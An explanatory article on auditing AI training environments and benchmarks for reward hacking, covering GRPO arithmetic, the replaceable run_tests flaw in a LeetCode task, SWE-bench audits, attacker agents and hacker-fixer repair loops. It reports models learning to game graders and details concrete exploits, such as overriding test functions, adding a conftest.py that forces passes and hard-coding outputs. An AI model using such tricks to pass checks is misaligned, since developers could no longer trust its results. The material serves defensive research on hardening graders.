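# Auditing AI training environments before training and by monitoring during it

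## How a flaw in a training task becomes a learned exploit

Auditing an AI training environment means searching a training task for ways to score well without doing the task, either before a model trains on it or during training. Audits are needed because of how reinforcement learning works. In this stage of training, a language model attempts tasks many thousands of times, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. People cannot read that many attempts, so most scoring is automatic. A test suite runs the model's code, a program compares the model's answer to a math problem with an answer key, or a second language model judges the attempt. Automatic scoring has gaps, and an attempt that exploits one can get full marks without doing the task. The algorithm then strengthens whatever produced that attempt, just as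 it would for a genuine solution, and the model may end up doing little else. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### A coding task with a replaceable test

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) presents a small public example built from programming puzzles on the website LeetCode. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a later version with more training runs. The model is Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba with about four billion parameters, which researchers outside the large laboratories can afford to train. The training set holds 992 puzzles of medium or hard difficulty and excludes any that the model already solved in all 16 of its attempts. Before training, about 20% of the model's answers were correct.

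One puzzle asks for the median of two sorted lists of numbers. The model receives the puzzle, a few worked examples, some starter code and a final note that its solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". It writes Python code in a single response, with reasoning mode off. A program then runs the code and calls `run_tests()`, which contains the puzzle's test cases. The answer earns 0.5 points if the code compiles and another 3.0 if every test case passes, so a full solution earns 3.5.

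The *environment* consists of the puzzle, any tools the model may use, and the program that scores the result. The scoring program is the *grader*, and the number it returns is the *reward*. The *policy* is the model as it stands at a given training step, so it changes slightly with every update. An *episode* is one attempt, from prompt to score. Here an episode is a single answer, but in other environments it can include a long series of tool calls.

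In Python, a later definition of a function replaces an earlier one with the same name. The environment defines its test function, `run_tests`, before it runs the model's code, so an answer that contains its own `run_tests` replaces the grader's. A two-line `run_tests` that does nothing earns 3.5 points, as long as the code above it compiles. The prompt gives the function's name but never mentions that the model could replace it. *Steering RL Training* presents this flaw as similar to a mistake that developers could easily make, for instance by putting the test cases in a setup block that runs before the model's code.

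The researchers also run the real tests on every answer to measure what the policy is doing, which lets them sort the answers into five kinds. The rewards below are for code that compiles.

| Kind of answer | What the code does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Solves the puzzle and leaves `run_tests` alone | 3.5 |
| Correct, with attempted hack | Solves the puzzle and also replaces `run_tests` | 3.5 |
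| Reward hack | Fails the real tests but passes its own `run_tests` | 3.5 |
| Attempted hack | Replaces `run_tests` and fails even its own version | 0.5 |
| Incorrect | Fails the real tests and leaves `run_tests` alone | 0.5 |

The first three kinds earn the same reward, and the reward is all that the training algorithm has to go on.

The hacks during training were more varied than one might expect from a small model. Some answers put a bare `return` in `run_tests`. Others hard-coded the outputs for a few cases and checked only those, included incorrect test cases that matched the incorrect solution, or printed the results without checking them. Some defined an `assertEqual` helper that never raises an error.

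### Group-relative policy optimization

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm that uses these rewards to update the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it and later used it at larger scale for its reasoning model R1. Related algorithms train a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO instead scores each answer only relative to the other answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't need that network. In the LeetCode environment, one training step runs as follows.

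1. The program draws 16 puzzles, and the current policy writes 16 answers to each, which makes 256 episodes.
2. The grader scores every answer.
3. Within each group of 16, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. The algorithm changes the parameters so that answers with positive advantage become more likely and answers with negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

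The next training step starts with new puzzles and the updated policy. In step 4, the algorithm assigns the same advantage to every token (word or word fragment) in the answer, as described in *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method. An answer that solves the puzzle and also redefines `run_tests` therefore gets credit for both, because the algorithm doesn't identify which lines deserved it.

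The size of the advantage depends on how many answers in the group pass. Suppose a group has K answers, of which k pass, and the others all receive the same low reward. Let Δ be the gap between the two rewards (3.0 here). The group mean then lies kΔ/K above the low reward, which leaves each pass (K−k)Δ/K above the mean. The standard deviation, with K−1 in the denominator as is usual for a sample, is $\Delta\sqrt{k(K-k)/(K(K-1))}$. Dividing one by the other cancels Δ and leaves

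$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}$$

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this expression to analyze the same LeetCode environment. Because Δ drops out, only the number of passes matters in such a group, so raising the reward for a pass from 3 points to 300 would change nothing.

If only one of the sixteen answers in a group passes, one reward is 3.5 and fifteen are 0.5, so the mean is 0.6875 and the standard deviation is 0.75. The passing answer has an advantage of (3.5 − 0.6875)/0.75 = 3.75, and each failure has −0.25. With eight passes, the mean is 2.0, the standard deviation is about 1.55, and each pass has an advantage of 0.97. With fifteen passes, each pass has an advantage of 0.25. If all sixteen answers pass or none do, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing.

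A passing answer therefore gets the largest advantage when few others in its group pass. (This holds per answer. Eight passes at 0.97 have a larger total effect than one at 3.75, but that effect is split among eight answers.) The formula ignores how an answer passed, which makes hard puzzles dangerous. On a puzzle that the policy solves about half the time, an exploit appears alongside seven or eight honest solutions, and every passing answer gets an advantage of roughly 0.9. On a puzzle that the policy never solves, sixteen honest attempts all score the same, and the policy learns nothing from them. If one of the sixteen happens to replace the test function, it gets an advantage of 3.75, and the exploit becomes the only thing the policy ever learns from that puzzle.

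### From one answer in a thousand to most of them

*Steering RL Training* reports that Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers before training, about one in 1,100. A user would almost never see this, but a training run generates so many answers that an attempt soon becomes likely. If the rate applies to each of the 256 answers in a step, the chance that at least one of them hacks or tries to is 1 − 0.9991²⁵⁶, about 21%. Over ten steps, with 2,560 answers, it is 90%. This calculation assumes that answers are independent, but attempts probably cluster on particular puzzles, which would delay the first one somewhat.

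In the 2025 experiments, the policy began to hack frequently after about 80 to 100 steps in every run without an intervention. On evaluation puzzles after training, 79% of its answers were hacks in the strict sense, meaning they failed the real tests but passed the ones the policy had substituted. Another 14% solved the puzzle but also replaced the test function. The 0.09% rate from before training includes attempted hacks, so it should be compared with the sum of the two, 93%. In some runs, plain hacks replaced the correct-but-overwriting answers late in training, so the policy was solving fewer puzzles.

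A run has sampled about 20,000 answers by step 80, and at the initial rate about 18 of them would be hacks or attempted hacks. Waiting for the first example therefore explains only part of the delay. The rest is presumably due to weak reinforcement early on. A failed attempt earns no more than an ordinary wrong answer, and a successful one on an easier puzzle shares the credit with honest solutions. As the rate climbs, more groups contain an exploit to reinforce, which raises the rate further. Li and colleagues took a policy from step 80 of a run without audits, when 24% of its training answers were hacks, and trained it for 40 more steps at a quarter of the original learning rate. With no intervention, hacks made up 53% of the answers over the last ten steps.

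The model seems to have learned to supply `run_tests` during training, rather than misreading the prompt as asking for it. It almost never supplied the function when given the same prompt before training, and Qwen3-4B stayed at about 0% after training on a version of the environment without the loophole. The evaluation used other names for the test function, such as `verify_answer`, so the trained model had learned something more general than writing one particular name.

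How soon hacking takes over depends on more than the starting rate. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs on LeetCode puzzles with two sizes of Qwen3 and recorded when hacks first made up half of the answers. A policy that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point than one that hacked less, and repeated runs of the same recipe reached it at different times. Runs with more answers per puzzle reached it sooner, as the arithmetic above would suggest, since the 21% chance per step rises to 60% with 64 answers to each of 16 puzzles. Putting easy puzzles first also tended to bring hacking on sooner than many other orderings. Deng and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the hard puzzles at the end, where correct answers are scarce and compete less with the exploit.

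The difficulty of the whole set also matters. Wong and colleagues ran ten unmonitored runs on the standard set, where the model starts at 20% correct, and all ten ended in reward hacking. On an easier set of the same size, where it starts at 49%, six of ten did. Ten runs per set are too few to compare those shares with much confidence, but hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easier set, a delay too large to attribute to chance.

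Two other small models also learned to hack when Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave them write access to the evaluator on LeetCode puzzles. Hacking reached 99.9% in Phi-4-mini and 78.9% in Llama-3.2-3B. Without write access, the trained models solved only 1.2% and 1.9% of the puzzles.

### Existing, reachable and exploited flaws

The statement that an environment has a flaw leaves open whether any model will ever use it. Three terms keep the possibilities apart.

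A flaw *exists* in an environment if some output would earn reward without doing the task as intended, whether or not a model ever produces that output. The replaceable `run_tests` was a flaw before anyone trained a model on it.

A flaw is *reachable* if the current policy has a realistic chance of producing an output that exploits it in the remaining episodes. In a run of 200 steps that draws 51,200 answers, an exploit that the policy produces once in 100,000 answers has about a 40% chance of appearing at least once. If the policy produces it once in a million answers, the chance is about 5%. There is no sharp boundary between reachable and unreachable flaws, and a flaw can become reachable during training. For example, a policy that learns to write longer programs may start to produce exploits that it was very unlikely to produce at step 1.

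A flaw is *exploited* if the policy produces such outputs during the run. Each such output is an *exploit*, and the *exploit rate* is the share of episodes that contain at least one. Reward hacking is the learned use of exploits, so it occurs only if training has made them more frequent.

Experiments show that a model may not learn to exploit a flaw if it rarely tries the exploit. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI assembled about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. Qwen is also the model family that learned to replace `run_tests` within a hundred steps. Asking for hacks made the policy more likely to produce them, even though the graders were the same.

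In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model must combine given numbers to hit a target, and it can cheat by altering the target in its own solution file. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sample solutions, some of which contained the hack, and reinforcement learning then amplified it. When they removed the samples containing the hack and ran the identical reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero throughout. The task was still unsafe because the flaw remained. When Li and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen2.5 model in the same environment without audits, a quarter of its answers were hacks by step 32.

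In an *accidental pass*, a policy writes an honest solution with a bug that the tests happen not to cover. The output is an exploit because it earned its reward without doing the task, which also means that the tests have a flaw and the policy has reached it. The definition doesn't depend on intent, and GRPO doesn't measure it, so the output gets the full advantage of 3.75 if it is the only pass in its group. A single accidental pass is not yet reward hacking, because the policy has not learned to repeat it.

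The ways a policy passes tests by accident may also be a poor guide to what it will learn. Deng and colleagues built a second LeetCode environment in which the prompt shows the example tests and passing them earns full reward. Among the answers that passed only the visible tests, genuine but incorrect attempts at a solution were fairly common, and hard-coding the expected outputs was much rarer. Yet hard-coding came to dominate during training. A likely reason is that it works on every puzzle with visible tests, while a particular incorrect program that happens to pass works on only one.

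A *deliberate exploit*, such as a nonsense solution followed by a `run_tests` that does nothing, is easy to classify because the flaw exists and the policy reached and exploited it. An answer that solves the puzzle but also replaces the test function is harder to classify. It did the task, so it isn't an exploit by the definition above, and Wong and colleagues leave it out of their hack rate. Deng and colleagues count it as a hack if the function it supplies is weaker than the real tests. Both choices are defensible, but the choice can change the exploit rate considerably, by up to 14 points in the 2025 evaluation. Such answers also encourage the policy to keep replacing the test function, since GRPO reinforces the replacement along with the solution.

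A grader can also reject correct answers. For example, the tests might require a particular output order that the puzzle leaves open, so a sound solution scores 0.5. This is not a flaw in the sense used here, because nothing has earned reward without doing the task, but it can make a real flaw worse. In a group with four correct answers and one hack, each of the five gets an advantage of 1.44 if the grader accepts them all. If it wrongly rejects the four correct answers, their advantage drops to −0.25, while the hack, now the only pass, gets 3.75. An audit that checks only for what the grader wrongly accepts would miss this.

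### Why developers audit

The *reward advantage of exploitation* is the extra average reward that a policy earns by exploiting flaws instead of doing the tasks as intended. In the LeetCode environment, an honest attempt that compiles and succeeds 20% of the time averages 0.5 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 1.1 points, while a working exploit earns 3.5, a large advantage of 2.4 points per episode. The advantage shrinks as the policy gets better at coding, but it is still about 1.95 at a success rate of 35%, roughly the policy's rate when hacking emerged in the experiments of Wong and colleagues. It would disappear only if the policy solved every problem, which it does not do on a training set chosen for difficulty.

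Flawed tasks thus favor a model that tries to satisfy the grader over one that tries to do the task. The direct result is a worse model, as the collapse to 1.2% in Wu and Tang's experiment shows. Some researchers worry more about what else such training selects for. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that training which produces reward hacking is also more likely to produce training-gaming, in which a model does whatever scores well during training, possibly to serve goals its developers never intended. This is an argument about incentives, and the growth of hacking on LeetCode puzzles does not by itself establish it.

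Developers can search for flaws at two points. In a *static audit*, before the training run, people or programs inspect the task and its grader, an *attacker* (a model or a person instructed to find exploits) tries to beat the grader, or the developers make a short trial run. Inspection and attack can reveal flaws whether or not the policy would ever reach them. *Training-time monitoring* checks the episodes of the real run for exploits, so it detects flaws that the policy is already exploiting, and GRPO may have begun to reinforce those exploits by then. Deng and colleagues note that loopholes become harder to close in advance as environments grow more complex, and that the policy may learn to hide its exploits from a monitor if the monitor's verdicts feed back into the reward.

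## Audits before training

The three forms of static audit are inspection, attack and trial runs, and each gives a different kind of evidence. A reviewer who suspects a flaw after inspection doesn't know whether exploiting it would earn reward, but a successful attack shows that it would. A trial run takes more resources and comes closest to showing what the real training run would reinforce.

Most of the evidence below comes from benchmarks, the public task sets that developers use to compare models. A benchmark task has the same parts as a training environment, so its grader can have the same flaws. Several audits examine SWE-bench, whose tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to that code. The grader then runs tests that fail on the old code and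 should pass after a correct fix, and tests that should pass both before and after. The project's own fix serves as the reference. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024, after three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

### Inspecting tasks and graders

Graders can accept wrong work or reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an inspection that found graders rejecting correct work. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

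They found serious problems in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the issue never mentioned. One task from the code checker Pylint has tests that import a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before any test runs. In 18.8%, the tests covered extra functionality. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests check three that the project's programmers had fixed together. Another 5.1% had other problems.

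The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and the audit gives no rate for the rest. Auditing only failed tasks also makes it hard to find graders that accept wrong work, because those graders tend to produce passes. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless cites this audit as evidence of tests that incorrect solutions can pass, although OpenAI had reported tests that reject correct solutions.

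OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports a search for both errors in the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents, which are coding models that could run the tests and read the surrounding code, then examined each flagged task several times before a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and it withdrew its February recommendation to use SWE-Bench Pro.

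Many of these tasks had overly strict tests, or instructions that left out something the tests required. Others had low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. Low coverage was the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent review and 9.4% according to the engineers (roughly 30 and 69 tasks, respectively). The two reviews differed more on low coverage than on any other category, and it is the category that matters most for reward hacking.

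Checklists can make inspection more systematic. Wang and colleagues reviewed known incidents of reward hacking on benchmarks and sorted their causes into eight classes.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The model and the grader share an environment, so the model can alter the grading |
| Answers shipped with the test | The model can reach the reference solution during its attempt |
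| Remote code execution | The grader runs code or data that the model controls |
| Judge prompt injection | Text in the model's output sways a judging model |
| Weak string matching | The right keywords earn credit without a right answer |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on a signal, such as a test report, that the model can change |
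| Excessive permissions | The model has powers that the task doesn't require, such as full internet access |

The replaceable `run_tests` in the LeetCode environment would count as an isolation failure, since the model's code can overwrite part of the grader. The researchers derived 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers from these classes and built BenchJack, a coding agent that does the inspection. BenchJack first maps the points where the grader handles anything the model controls. It then scans for the eight classes, partly by using conventional programs that search code for known danger signs, such as a command that executes text as code.

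Wang and colleagues report 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so the total is a poor measure of how exposed a benchmark is. One shared mistake can do more damage than a long list of bugs in individual tasks, because it can make every score meaningless.

### Attacking the grader

In its last stage, BenchJack writes an exploit that goes through the benchmark's official procedure and uses only information and actions available to a model during an evaluation. On nine of the ten benchmarks, the exploits earned near-perfect scores without solving a single task. The exploit for SWE-bench Verified needed only nine lines of code. The benchmark's grader restores the listed test files before running them but leaves other new files in place, and the testing tool PyTest automatically loads any file named `conftest.py`. A patch that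 adds such a file can change every test result to a pass.

BenchJack reads the grader's code while it designs an exploit. A policy in training usually can't read that code, so Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, gave their attackers only the task and an instruction to pass without solving it. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) attacked 1,968 tasks done by typing commands in a terminal. They got past the grader in 4,848 attempts. A judging model classified a quarter of those passes as honest solutions, although the attackers had been told to cheat. The remaining 3,632 attempts hacked 323 tasks, or 16% of the total. The researchers read the results for the first 49 hacked tasks themselves and found no false alarms.

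Many tasks had several unrelated flaws. One task asks the model to set up a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Attackers passed by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process that looked like the display server, and replacing the program that reports resolutions with a script that prints the three expected lines. A grader that checks only whether the reporting program is genuine would still accept the other two tricks.

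The number of hackable tasks reported also depends on how researchers count them. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%. For the widely used Terminal-Bench 2.0, it reports 47 of 89 tasks, where the earlier paper had 13. Both papers report exactly 3,632 successful attacks, so the newer figures probably come from a recount, not from stronger attackers. The recount may have treated tasks that appear in more than one benchmark differently. BenchJack got a near-perfect score on an 89-task version of Terminal-Bench for another reason, which is that it had read the grader and could use one weakness against every task.

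### When a passing patch is an exploit

A patch from a model told to cheat may still be a correct fix. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) checks for this by running every passing patch against the reference fix. The audit covers 49 tasks, which are the first 50 in SWE-bench Verified minus one whose reference fix failed in Rajan's setup. The tasks come from the astronomy library Astropy and the web framework Django.

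1. The attacker receives the issue, the tests that a fix should make pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, with a note that the exploit must not be this fix. It proposes up to three patches and rates its confidence in each.
2. Patches with a confidence of at least 7 out of 10 run against the tests in Docker, a system that gives each task an isolated copy of the software it needs.
3. A program compares the text of each passing patch with the reference fix, ignoring spacing and comments. If they match, the patch is not an exploit.
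4. For the remaining patches, Claude Opus 5.5 writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks the inputs that the issue describes. The script runs on the reference fix and on the patch, and the task counts as hackable if any result differs. (It runs twice on the reference fix, to exclude inputs with random results.)

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 of 127 patches passed, on 14 of the 49 tasks. On three of those 14, the only passing patches were copies of the reference fix, so 11 tasks (22.4%) count as hackable. Counting every pass gives 28.6%, the figure in the paper's first version. Some exploits are blatant. An Astropy patch checks which function called it and changes its behavior only inside two particular tests. A patch for a Django task about binary data returns the literal text `memoryview` whatever the data contains.

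As the attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reproduced the reference fix much more often when the prompt left it out, in 28 of 91 passing patches over three runs, compared with 6 of 141 when the prompt included it. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the fix. The model may also have memorized some fixes, since OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of SWE-bench Verified fixes, and GPT-5.2 reproduced one exactly.

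A patch can behave differently from the reference fix and still be correct. In a Django issue about an empty list of fields, the reference fix handles any empty collection, while an attacker's patch handles only an empty list. That patch counts as different, though it arguably resolves the issue. A stricter count therefore includes only differences on inputs described in the issue. The table gives the number of tasks out of 49, and percentages are averaged where there were several runs.

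| Attacker | Some patch passes | Hackable: a passing patch behaves differently | Difference on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 14 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, three runs | 32, 33, 31 | 28, 29, 28 (57.8%) | 12, 11, 9 (21.8%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 without the reference fix, three runs | 22, 28, 22 | 14, 18, 15 (32.0%) | 5, 7, 3 (10.2%) |

The tests were the same in all seven runs. A stronger attacker raised the hackable share from 22.4% to 57.8%, and withholding 30 lines of text lowered it to 32.0%. Repeating the attack also exposed more tasks. The three runs of Sonnet 5.5 with the reference fix together hacked 35 different tasks, or 71%. A hackability rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and it means little unless the auditor also reports which model attacked, what it could see and how often it tried. The runs without the reference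 fix are a better guide to what a policy will do in training, because a policy doesn't see the answer.

Rajan also looked for signs that hackable tasks inflate benchmark scores. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 tasks in its first run. Across 134 public submissions, models passed those tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks with the same difficulty rating. Most of that gap seems to come from the tasks being easier to pass, because the gap is 27.1 points for the 32 tasks on which the attacker got any patch through, honest or not. When Rajan pooled the three attacker runs, hackable tasks still had somewhat higher pass rates than other tasks the attacker passed (p = 0.014), which suggests a real but modest effect.

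The paper is a preprint by a single author, and the sample is small. The 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, and even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around the 22.4% would be about 13% to 36%. A person read the 20 passing patches by Sonnet 4 that were not plain copies and judged that eight tasks, or 16.3%, had genuine hacks. No person read the 179 differing patches by Sonnet 5.5. Claude models both carried out the attacks and wrote the scripts, so the attackers and the scripts may miss the same problems. Because a script with a dozen inputs can miss a difference, Rajan treats the hackable counts as lower bounds for the attacker tested.

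The same method gave lower rates on some newer benchmarks. Sonnet 5.5 made one attempt per task seeing only what a model would see, and usually another after reading the tests. It hacked 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 1 of 67 in Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks ask for scientific results. A more persistent attacker, given up to an hour per task, finished its attempts on 61 science graders and beat none of them. But when Rajan corrupted the reference solutions' outputs for 40 science tasks by scaling, shuffling or deleting values, five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One gave full reward to a table whose key entries were all "not a number", because it checked only the row count and the minimum value. This test uses no language model, and it finds loose tolerances that an attacker looking for shortcuts may never probe.

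### Wrong fixes in accepted training data

Attacks show what a grader would accept, but not what it has accepted when nobody asked for cheating. To find that out, Rajan examined data already used to train a model. The data came from SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks with artificially inserted bugs. The SWE-smith team had released 5,016 attempts that they used to fine-tune a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. They kept only attempts whose patches passed the tests, so the tests acted as a reward.

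Rajan recovered 3,973 patches, of which 280 matched the reference fix. From the rest he took one attempt per task in 12 code repositories and got a clear result for 873. In 530 of them (60.7%), the patch behaved differently from the reference fix on some input. In 169 (19.4%), it did so on a case the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which didn't see those verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged another 32 wrong. The rate of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if one is enough.

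Some of the wrong fixes look like deliberate cheating. One detects the random numbers that the tests use and returns prepared answers from a table. Others are careless mistakes, such as a patch that loads only 400 of the 589 components it should. In 15 cases, the accepted patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did, so a purely mechanical comparison with the reference would have wrongly counted those patches against the model.

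Other training sets gave similar or lower rates. In R2E-Gym, Rajan's first model reviewer judged 5.4% of 485 accepted patches to be wrong fixes. In NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, the figure was 2.3% of 384, after a lighter search and a stricter review. No person labeled any of these cases.

Rajan does not claim that the few percent of wrong fixes harmed the models. Even a small share could matter, though, because in the Countdown-Code experiments reinforcement learning later amplified hacks that were among the fine-tuning samples. It is doubtful that accidental and half-finished fixes have the same effect, because they rarely work on a second task.

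### Repairing flawed graders

When an audit finds an exploit, a test added to block it should reject the exploit but accept the reference fix and other correct solutions. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write tests to block the exploits from its own attack and ran them on the reference fix. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the fix, so training with them would punish correct work. One test expected Django's `escape` function to decode special characters, when its purpose is to encode them.

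Asking a model whether a repair works was also unreliable. A judging model predicted which tests would block their exploits. Execution could settle 61 of its positive verdicts, and 31 were correct. Of the other 30 tests, 14 failed on the reference fix and 16 passed on both the fix and the exploit. In the run without a prior check against the reference fix, the judge counted seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. Rajan's software also applied some patches only partially without reporting an error.

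Later repairs did better. For 324 wrong fixes that Rajan eventually confirmed in the SWE-smith data, newer models produced 290 tests that pass on the reference fix and fail on the wrong one. Each test blocks the known wrong patch but may not block other wrong patches.

After one round of patches, almost all of BenchJack's original exploits failed. But when BenchJack attacked again, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. On those four, up to three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of hackable tasks below 10%. Some of the other benchmarks run the model and the grader in the same environment, and Wang and colleagues conclude that these need a redesign.

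Zhong and colleagues automate the rounds in a *hacker-fixer loop*. One model attacks the grader, another changes the grader to reject the exploit, and a third attempts the task honestly to check that the new grader still accepts correct work. The loop ends when the attacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out. The researchers let the attacker read the grader's code to make up for its being a fairly weak model.

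Access to the grader's code mattered on KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics processors and the reward depends on the speedup over a reference program. The attacker found the reference program in memory and slowed it down by making it do useless calculations, which produced a reported speedup of nearly 94,000 times. This trick did not appear in any of 49 attempts without that access.

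The loop cut the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks on KernelBench from 76% to zero, but the repaired grader also began to reject all of Gemini's honest solutions. The loop did not detect this because the researchers, to save computing time, had replaced the honest solver with a fixed reference solution that never used the standard method for loading custom code. After a model relaxed two of the new restrictions, the grader accepted 98% of the honest solutions and still blocked the attacks. On Terminal-Bench, where a model acted as the honest solver, the attack success rate fell from 39% to 17%, and the share of honest attempts accepted fell from 76% to 65%.

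Zeng and colleagues largely avoided that loss on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They first moved the grader into a separate environment that receives only the files it has to check. Every repair then had to pass a review, accept a collection of known good solutions and let a model solve the task from scratch. The success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks fell from 69.9% to 30.1% with the separation alone, and to 12.1% after the repairs. Over the whole process, its honest success rate went from 93.1% to 91.2%. But when Opus 5 could read the repaired grader, 63.1% of its attacks succeeded. Most of these environments therefore still contain flaws, though a model that can't see the grader seldom exploits them.

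Some tasks can't be repaired. One requires the model to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but a grader in the same container can't distinguish the result from an ordinary deletion. Even extensive manual repair can leave tasks open to hacking. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, yet one-shot attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the resulting version.

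### Trial runs

Developers can use a trial run of reinforcement learning to find exploits in an environment before the real run. In a simple version, the prompt tells the model to look for unintended exploits, use any it finds, and write "CHEAT:" with an explanation each time. Developers can also add a small reward for each genuine exploit and a small penalty for each false report. They search the outputs for the label, check which exploits are real, repair the environment, and continue until no new ones appear. The real run then uses an ordinary prompt.

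The idea is that training in a flawed environment would teach the model to exploit it anyway, and the prompt makes the model more likely to do so openly. The method's proposer had tried it in only one environment and called it barely tested. It should work best for exploits that a model has to think through, such as editing a test file. A model that drifts into flattering its human raters may never reason about it and therefore never label it. The model would probably fail to report habits it had before the trial run, too. Plain GRPO also gives the model no reason to keep labeling, because labeled and unlabeled exploits earn the same reward.

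A short trial with an ordinary prompt could reveal no hacking even in an environment full of flaws, because EleutherAI's Qwen models learned to hack slowly when they weren't asked to. The result also depends on the model. EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on examples of some exploits and tested them on others. When the prompt asked for hacks, both succeeded on about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen fewer than 5%. If one model doesn't hack during a trial, that is weak evidence that another won't, even if both are equally good at finding exploits.

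A trial could be much shorter if developers could estimate the probability of an exploit while it is still too rare to observe. In a later experiment, EleutherAI tried this with *importance sampling*, which draws samples from a distribution in which the rare event is common and then corrects for the distortion.

The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning. This copy, the donor, then wrote reasoning of its own that often led to exploits. They gave the first few words of that reasoning to the model under study and let it finish the answer. For one task with m such openings, the estimated probability of an exploit is

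$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

Here $y_i$ is an opening, and $E_i$ is 1 if the finished answer is an exploit and 0 otherwise. The model under study would write that opening unprompted with probability $p(y_i)$, and the donor with probability $q(y_i)$. If the donor is 10,000 times as likely as the model under study to write the opening, an exploit that follows it counts as one ten-thousandth of an exploit.

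EleutherAI tested the method on several checkpoints (saved versions) of GPT-OSS-20B from fine-tuning that taught the model to exploit. The actual rates come from large numbers of ordinary attempts.

| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00029 | 0.000000003 |
| 6 | 0.0030 | 0.00005 |
| 15 | 0.0045 | 0.00000005 |
| 25 | 0.011 | 0.00031 |
| 44 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 1.1 |

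At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. They came close only when exploits were common enough to count directly, and some of the late ones exceed 1, which no probability can. The early error is in the dangerous direction. In a run of 51,200 answers, the measured rate at checkpoint 1 would yield about 15 exploits, while the estimate suggests that there would almost certainly be none. (The measured rate at that checkpoint is itself rough, as it rests on about two exploits in some 10,000 attempts.)

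The method failed because it depended on models reasoning about an exploit before using one. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of exploits had no exploit-related words in the reasoning, compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. Most early exploits seem to have been accidents that followed ordinary reasoning. The donor's openings were all aimed at cheating, so they missed the most common route to an exploit.

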